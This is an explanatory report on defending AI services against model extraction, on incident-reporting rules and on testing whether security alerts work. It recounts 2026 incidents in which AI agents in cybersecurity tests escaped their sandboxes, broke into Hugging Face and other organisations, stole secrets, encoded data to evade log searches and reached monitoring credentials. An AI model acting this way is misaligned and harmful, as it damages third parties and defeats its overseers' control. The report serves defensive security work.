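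False confirmation makes such errors harder to correct. If Google bans an account because Anthropic flagged its IP address, and then reports the ban, Anthropic may mistake the report for independent evidence against the address. Each shared indicator should therefore include its original source, the reason for suspicion and an expiry date, and the company that issued it needs a way to withdraw it.

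A provider can avoid most wrongful bans by treating a match with a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, and never as sufficient grounds for a ban. Suppose 20 of its million accounts are hostile, and the indicator matches half of the hostile accounts and 1 in 100,000 honest ones. It then matches ten of each, so banning every match would be wrong half the time. The indicator is still very useful, because it cuts the provider's search from a million accounts to 20. If the provider's own detector flags 80% of hostile accounts and 0.1% of honest ones, and errs independently of the indicator, the two together will pick out eight hostile accounts and, on average, 0.01 honest ones.

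### The White House memo and what followed

The US government can see more than any one company if several companies report to it and it adds its own intelligence. In its memo of April 23, 2026, the White House promised to tell AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including the tactics and actors involved. It also promised to help companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

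The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, according to Government Executive (2026), a presidential memo directed senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies on preventing the theft and copying of advanced models. NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their advisory in September. Because it was public, it could reach every provider at once, but it also showed the distillers what investigators had noticed.

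The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, would set up a more formal channel for companies to report extraction to the government voluntarily and confidentially. Officials would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the networks that sell them accounts, and would publish a list of the attackers. The president could then impose sanctions. Just Security supports the bill but acknowledges industry's concern that having to screen customers against the list would burden cloud companies.

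The April memo didn't settle the competition question, because a White House promise of better coordination doesn't bind a court. It also set no deadline for passing on a warning.

### Does extraction count as a reportable incident?

All of these channels are voluntary, but some laws require companies to report incidents to an authority. Two test cases for these laws are a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which used fraudulent accounts but no break-in, and a theft in which someone copies the weight files.

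The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives companies that sign it two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

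The code counts the exfiltration of model weights as a cybersecurity breach. Its glossary defines exfiltration as unauthorised access to, or transfer of, weights or associated assets "from their secure storage". Copying the weight files clearly qualifies. Distillation takes nothing out of storage, so the Alibaba campaign doesn't qualify. But the code's list of breaches is open-ended, and a lawyer could argue that a campaign on that scale is another kind of serious breach, or that it seriously harms the company's property. Both arguments stretch the text when the operator has only lied about their identity and asked questions, but they are stronger for OpenAI's July case.

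Companies may not have to report even stolen weights. Under the code's glossary, the act's definitions override the code's own, and theft isn't among the four results the act lists. But a company that has signed a code naming weight exfiltration would find it hard to defend staying silent.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a company would have no duty to tell California about a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

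The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in damage to property, including intangible property. The damage must come from an incident in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A competitor who copies a valuable model by distillation only gets it to answer questions, so the loss doesn't qualify. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as lost property either, according to a California Assembly analysis.

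New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Legislators modelled its final version on California's law, so it will probably treat distillation the same way.

Which general rules on cyber incidents apply depends on what the attacker took and from whom. The EU's data protection regulation gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Distillation won't usually trigger this requirement, because the attacker receives answers to their own prompts. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies, among others, to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Under the detailed rules for cloud companies, the theft of trade secrets counts as significant, and stolen weights would very likely qualify. In the United States,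 listed companies must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

| Rule | Fraudulent accounts | Stolen weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably not | Yes | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only after death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Probably only after harm | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
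| EU data protection | Only if personal data leaks | Only if personal data leaks | 72 hours |
| NIS2, for cloud companies | Doubtful | Very likely | 24 hours |
| US rules for listed companies | Doubtful | If it matters to investors | 4 business days |

Misuse of a model can be reportable even when distillation isn't. In the espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025, the operators used Claude to break into other organisations, and the EU code lists cyberattacks alongside stolen weights. The code's five-day reporting deadline would have passed halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. The operation would probably not be reportable under SB 53, which took effect afterwards, because people approved its main steps and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion.

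The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. The EU code largely avoids this problem because the first report needs only basic facts, such as approximate dates, the harm and the response so far, and the company can note what it doesn't yet know. An analysis of the cause can wait until later reports, which are due at least every four weeks.

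The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow, but the concern is reasonable. If Google told OpenAI that someone was offering OpenAI's weights for sale, the message could give OpenAI the reasonable suspicion that requires a report within five days. Google's lawyers might then hesitate to put future warnings in writing.

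### Deadlines and the speed of campaigns

An attacker collecting answers at the Alibaba campaign's rate of 640,000 a day would have 1.92 million after 72 hours, 3.2 million after five days and 9.6 million after 15 days. The DeepSeek campaign in July lasted 14 days. Even if a company had discovered it on the first day and had to report it under California's 15-day rule, the campaign could have ended before the report was due.

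These deadlines matter more to the provider the operator turns to next than to the company that files the report, which can close the accounts at once and do the paperwork later. But the next provider may never see the report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention competitors. Competitors will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

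Public disclosure has been slower still. OpenAI published its account of the July campaign 64 days after shutting the campaign down. It may have warned other companies privately much sooner, but a provider that relied on the public account would have had no warning during those nine weeks. In that time, an operator who had moved to that provider could have collected 6.4 million answers at 100,000 a day.

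If an operator's software switches providers automatically, a warning has to reach other companies within minutes or hours to help, which in practice means that their systems have to exchange warnings automatically. Even a warning within 24 hours can be too late to prevent the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the files in a few hours unless there is a low cap on outgoing data. A prompt warning could still help other companies check whether the same intruder is in their networks.

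## Why alerts fail to fire, and how to test them

A week without alerts can mean that nobody attacked, or that someone did and the alert never came. A company can find out whether its alerts work only by sending something through the system that should raise one and checking whether it arrives.

An alert can fail at seven points. The service may not record the event, the log feed may stop, or a change in the data's format may break the rule that reads it. The attack's score may stay under the threshold, or a suppression rule may hide the alert. The message may not reach anyone who can act, or someone may read it and decide to do nothing. If each step works 98% of the time and the failures are independent, about 87% of attacks lead to a response.

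### How late companies noticed the 2026 agent incidents

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies' own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have their models attempt break-ins in closed environments to measure what the models can do. In 2026 both companies found that models in these tests had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. An alert about these break-ins had to get through the same seven steps as an alert about an attack by an outside customer.

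| What happened | When it began | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents got unauthorised internet access | May 26 | An OpenAI team, at about the same time |
| The agents took administrator control of an internal OpenAI service | June 26 | OpenAI's responders, on July 5 |
| The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 |
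| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, on July 24 |

The OpenAI dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the Anthropic dates from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started checking its test runs on July 23 because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs, found suspicious ones the same day, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. Evidence of the earliest break-in had therefore been in its files for at least 12 weeks. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

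When an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, PyPI's own security systems responded quickly, removing it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

### Events that nobody recorded or checked

Sampling and default settings leave gaps in an AI service's logs, and a detector can't find an attack that wasn't logged. In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, described in 2024 how the State Department caught them. The department paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that logged access to individual messages, and its analysts had written their own rule to search the log. Customers on cheaper licences didn't have this log.

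A record also can't trigger an alert if no detector reads it. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Six of the 141,006 runs led to break-ins, so a random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one.

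The simplest test is for a provider to send a marked request through every endpoint, region and cloud platform, then search the logs for each one. It can also compare the list of computing jobs it pays for with the list of jobs its monitors cover. A forgotten test environment would appear only on the first list.

Some tests should try an action that is supposed to fail. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, knew that the environment's machines could reach the internet. A small program that tried to open an outside web page before each evaluation, and raised an alarm if it succeeded, would probably have exposed the mistake in seconds. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

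### Feeds that stop without warning

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a device that decrypted network traffic and inspected it for attacks. The device needed a valid digital certificate to do this. When the certificate expired, the device kept passing encrypted traffic through but stopped inspecting it.

When attackers broke into Equifax on May 13, 2017, the company's traffic inspection was off because a certificate had expired. The attackers spent 76 days inside, sent about 9,000 database queries and took personal data on about 148 million people. On July 29, Equifax staff installed a new certificate and saw suspicious traffic almost at once. Official reports differ on how long inspection had been off. A House of Representatives committee put it at 19 months, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, wrote that the certificate had expired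 about ten months before the breach. The committee also found that Equifax had let at least 324 certificates expire, including 79 used to monitor business-critical parts of its network.

A *heartbeat* exposes this kind of failure. One program sends a harmless event at regular intervals, and a second program raises an alarm if the event doesn't arrive. The heartbeat has to take the same path as real traffic. Checking that Equifax's device was switched on would have found nothing wrong. Regular encrypted requests containing a harmless phrase that the device was set to flag would have stopped producing alerts when the certificate expired, revealing the fault that day.

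Records sometimes get lost for innocent reasons, so the alarm needs some tolerance. Suppose a provider sends a heartbeat every minute and 1% go missing at random. Raising an alarm at each missing heartbeat would cause about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for three in a row would cause

1,440 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0014 a day

or about one every two years. The extra wait is cheap, since a campaign at the Alibaba rate of 640,000 answers a day would collect about 1,300 answers in three minutes.

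A heartbeat that passes through one server does not test the other 99. To catch partial losses, the provider can compare counts from separate systems. If the billing system charged customers for a million requests and the detector scored 990,000, 10,000 requests went unchecked.

An intruder might also interfere with the monitoring. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, according to OpenAI's technical report. The secrets included sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which could help an attacker silence a sensor or fake its heartbeats. Putting an unpredictable signed number in each heartbeat makes faking it harder. The program that waits for the heartbeats should run on separate equipment and have its own way to call someone.

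### Rules that no longer match the data

Suppose a rule flags accounts whose answers average more than 5,000 tokens, and an engineer renames the field that holds the token count. The rule now reads a blank, which doesn't count as more than 5,000, so it flags nobody. Nothing crashes, and the heartbeat still arrives on time unless it tests that rule.

This seems to be common. CardinalOps, which sells tools for managing detection rules, reported in 2025 that about 13% of the rules it examined could not work, for reasons such as missing fields and misconfigured data sources. The company benefits from a high figure, and its customers may not be typical. But even at a third of that rate, a provider with 300 rules would have about 13 that could not work.

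A format mismatch can also cause a visible failure. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released new detection content that used 21 fields, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike said earlier tests had passed because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st field, so the software had never needed to read it.

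Many teams test a rule by keeping one record that should trigger it and running the rule on that record after every change. This catches mistakes in the rule but misses changes in the data, because the saved record is still in the old format. The provider should have the live service generate a fresh record for each test. The provider should also track how often each field is blank. If the token count goes from blank in 0.1% of records to blank in all of them overnight, something upstream has changed.

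Attackers deliberately change the format of data, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face encoded what they stole. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT firm's summary of Hugging Face's report, says that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding. A rule that searched for the text of a password would have missed most of the secrets, even though they were all in the logs. A replay test should therefore include both encoded and plain copies of the attack.

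### Scores that stay under the threshold

According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals in response to the agents, but the signals' severity wasn't raised as it should have been, and nothing combined them while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI triage system with finding the intrusion by correlating signals. Both accounts can be true if the system correlated the signals late. The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access.

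Scoring signals separately can greatly weaken a detector. Suppose one machine in 10,000 has an intruder, and each of three signals is ten times as common on those machines as on others. One signal raises the chance of an intruder to about 0.1%, which few teams would investigate. If the signals are independent, all three together raise it to about 9%.

To find out what stays under the threshold, a provider can replay an attack at several strengths.

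1. It saves the traffic from a past extraction campaign before its normal retention period ends, or generates similar prompts if privacy rules prevent this.
2. It opens test accounts and sends the prompts through the live endpoint.
3. It repeats the test with the same prompts spread over more accounts, mixed with ordinary requests or reworded.
4. It records whether an alert came, which detector raised it, and how many answers the test accounts had collected by then.
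5. It removes the test traffic from the data that detectors use as their picture of normal behaviour, so that it doesn't contaminate them.

Suppose a provider finds in testing that 20,000 prompts a day trigger an alert after two hours when they come from ten accounts, after three days when they come from 100, and never when they come from 1,000. The provider then knows roughly which campaigns its alerts miss, and it can move the threshold, improve account linking or accept the gap.

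A test should record which detector fired, because an alert can come from the wrong one. If all the test accounts are an hour old, a rule against busy new accounts may fire while the extraction detector does not. A real attacker with older accounts would then go undetected. The test accounts should have realistic ages and payment histories, which means creating some of them months in advance.

Replaying a campaign the size of Alibaba's through 25,000 accounts would be expensive. A provider could instead write artificial records straight into the log store. This tests the scoring at full scale but skips the gateway and the logging, so the provider would still need a smaller test that starts with a real request.

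### Suppression rules and silent rules

Analysts write suppression rules to stop repeated false alarms. If a customer triggers an alert by running the same maths benchmark every Monday, hiding that alert saves time. But such rules often stay in place after the reason for them is gone. If the customer leaves and a reseller takes over the account, the rule may hide alerts about the reseller's traffic.

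Software makers sometimes ask customers to exempt their products from security scans. SolarWinds, whose software manages large computer networks, advised customers to exclude its folders from antivirus scans so that the product would work properly. In 2020 attackers hid malware in official SolarWinds updates that reached thousands of customers. Scanners might well have missed the malware at first, since it was new and carried a valid signature. But for customers who had followed the advice, scans would keep missing it in the excluded folders even after antivirus companies knew what to look for.

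An alert can also fail because a person wrongly dismisses it as a false positive. Anthropic reports that during model training, automated monitors flagged exercises in which a model could cheat, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. These weren't attacks, but a provider that lets analysts close alerts with one click takes the same risk. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

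A suppression rule should have an owner, a reason, narrow conditions and an expiry date. The system should still log the alerts it suppresses, so that someone can check a random sample. The decisive test is to replay an attack that meets the rule's conditions. For example, if a rule exempts a customer who runs benchmarks, and extraction traffic from that customer's account raises no alert at any volume, the rule is too broad.

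Teams have more trouble judging rules that never fire. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals about how teams manage rules for detecting network intrusions. They found that the number of alerts and false positives a rule produces strongly influences how teams manage it. This draws attention to noisy rules. If a rule has been silent for a year, there may have been nothing to detect, or the rule may have been broken the whole time, and its alert history can't show which. Before retiring the rule, the team should test it with an event that ought to trigger it. If no alert comes, the rule needs repair, and the team can then decide whether the attack is still worth watching for.

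### Messages that don't reach anyone who can act

In March 2017, two months before the break-in, Equifax received a warning about the software flaw that the attackers would use and e-mailed it to its system administrators. GAO reported that the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for installing the fix didn't get the message. Equifax then scanned its systems for the flaw, but the scan didn't look in the folder that contained the vulnerable software. It found nothing, which gave staff a reason to stop looking.

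At OpenAI, information failed to pass between teams. In late May, an internal team saw an agent getting internet access it shouldn't have had and using an improvised message board where agents in separate tests left each other notes. On July 5, after the agents had knocked an internal service offline, another group of responders discovered it was compromised. OpenAI writes that the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the flaw they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the next day the agents were back on the internet by another route.

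Contact lists go out of date quickly because people change jobs, phones and shifts. A provider can extend its heartbeat to a person by sending a test page at a random time each week and requiring a reply. Some test pages should come at night and on weekends. The intrusion at Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

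A reply to a test alert shows only that the alert reached someone, so the test should also ask the responder to name who can stop the affected system and then to reach that person. To test whether teams share findings that matter to several of them, the provider can plant an odd but harmless event with one team and check a day later whether the others have heard about it.

### Alerts that someone saw and set aside

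In the Target breach of 2013, analysts in Bangalore passed an alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which didn't act on it. According to a staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee, the first alerts came on November 30, and more followed on December 2, the day the attackers began moving stolen data out of the network. The Justice Department contacted Target on December 12. Three days later, Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware. The attackers took about 40 million card numbers. Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. If so, the alert failed because of the team's judgement, and a more prominent alert might not have changed the decision.

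OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement on June 27, the day after the agents took administrator control of the internal service. A monitoring tool reported that something in the research network was scanning for open connections. The responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were exchanging notes through the service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

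Tracing the alert to an authorised test showed who was responsible, but not that the activity itself was authorised. Analysts who deal with false alarms all day get used to closing a case once they find an innocent source, and AI triage systems that check alerts against planned maintenance or product launches can make the same mistake. Stopping that run might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from later runs, but it would have given OpenAI two weeks to work out what its agents were doing.

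OpenAI's responders should now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June 27 activity had set off such an alert, this rule should have led to a pause, because the responders knew that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

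The rule will also interrupt legitimate work, and more so as alerts increase. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A company can't pause everything for each incident, so the rule's usefulness depends heavily on which alerts the company classes as severe.

Only a planned exercise can test such judgements. In a *tabletop exercise*, staff talk through an invented attack and say what they would do. It is inexpensive and quickly reveals disagreements about who may shut down what. In a live exercise, a few people run a realistic attack without telling the analysts on duty that it is a drill. At least one person who knows about the drill needs the authority to stop it, in case the analysts start banning real customers or miss a real attack at the same time.

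A good exercise for an AI company would copy the June 27 case. The drill team would run an approved security test that gradually does things nobody approved, and see whether the analysts notice the difference. The team would record when the first alert came, when someone understood it and when the activity stopped. Averaging these times across drills can hide a serious problem. If nine drills end in 20 minutes and the tenth takes two days, the mean is about five hours.

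Exercises also show whether responders' tools will work during an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. A drill with realistic logs would have revealed before the attack that the commercial models blocked such requests.

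### A map of detectors against MITRE ATLAS

A team that tests every detector it has may still have no detector for some attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue called ATLAS that helps teams find these gaps. It groups attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aim, such as getting access or stealing data, and lists techniques for each. It also includes case studies of real incidents and researchers' demonstrations.

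A provider can list the techniques that apply to its service and note which detector covers each one. The detectors and results below are invented.

| ATLAS technique | Detector | Last full test |
|---|---|---|
| Extract AI Model | Text comparison on linked accounts | Alert after 3 hours |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Limit on outgoing data | No alert |
| Cost Harvesting | Spending alarm on each access key | Never tested |
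| Craft Adversarial Data | None | None |

The map lists detectors for three of the four techniques, but its last column shows that only one is a detector that the provider knows to work.

Even the entry for model extraction could mislead, because it covers everything from solving equations to collecting ordinary chat answers. The MMD test caught generated extraction prompts but missed those drawn mostly from real conversations, and both fall under the same ATLAS heading. The provider should split a broad technique into the versions that its detectors handle differently. It should also avoid using the number of filled rows as a score, because one uncovered technique that attackers use every day matters more than ten that they have never used.

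### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the alerting system misses a share m of attacks like the ones in the test. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them produce no miss is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A high miss rate makes a clean record unlikely. The usual 95% bound is the value of m at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

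because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without a miss | Miss rates above this are ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that misses one attack in 12 would still pass all 30 tests about 7% of the time. A single miss in 30 raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 15%. If the team fixes the fault and repeats the same 30 tests, a clean result shows that the fix works on those tests. The earlier miss still counts, because the team changed the system to pass them. The team needs new tests to learn how the repaired system handles other attacks.

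The tests also have to be independent. Thirty replays of one campaign on one afternoon are no more independent than Khilar's windows from a single week. A better set would vary the attack, the day, the region and the people on duty. This is easy with automatic tests, which a provider can run hundreds of times a month, but hard with live exercises. A company that holds one exercise a quarter would need seven and a half years to do 30, and most of the staff and software would have changed by then.

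Passing a test is also weak evidence that an alert will still work next month. Equifax's inspection device could have passed a test the day before its certificate expired. A fault that begins at a random time lasts, on average, half the interval between tests before a test reveals it. That is about 45 days with quarterly tests, as long as the entire Alibaba campaign, and half a day with daily tests. OpenAI's technical report lists planned changes, including automated probes that regularly check whether controls work and decoys that act as tripwires.

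### Attacks that nobody has tried before

The 3/n bound covers only attacks drawn from the same population as the tests. If a provider replays 300 variations on MiniMax's campaign without a miss, it has good evidence about similar campaigns, but no number of these replays can bound how often the system will miss operators using a new method.

Tests with known attacks also tend to overstate how well detectors work, because the team has usually built or tuned the detectors with those attacks in mind. OpenAI reports that its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The actual alert came eight days after the break-in began. But OpenAI also writes that, for its retrospective reviews, it used the investigation's findings to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors benefit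 from the same improvements, the result shows only that they can catch an incident whose details their designers already knew.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with tests of the models themselves. In its later assessment of the incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. These should catch a repeat, but the next failure may be one that no existing test covers.

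A provider can still learn something about new attacks if it keeps the people who design the tests apart from the people who design the detectors. The testers might be outside specialists or an AI system told to extract the model by any method it can find. The first attempt with each method is the most informative, because after that the detector team knows about the method. When another company or a research group publishes a new attack, the provider should try it on its existing detectors before updating them, and record the result.

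Over time, these first attempts give a fair but rough estimate of how well the system detects new attacks. If a provider tried eight new attacks in a year and caught five, its observed detection rate would be 63%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. That range also assumes that published attacks resemble unpublished ones.
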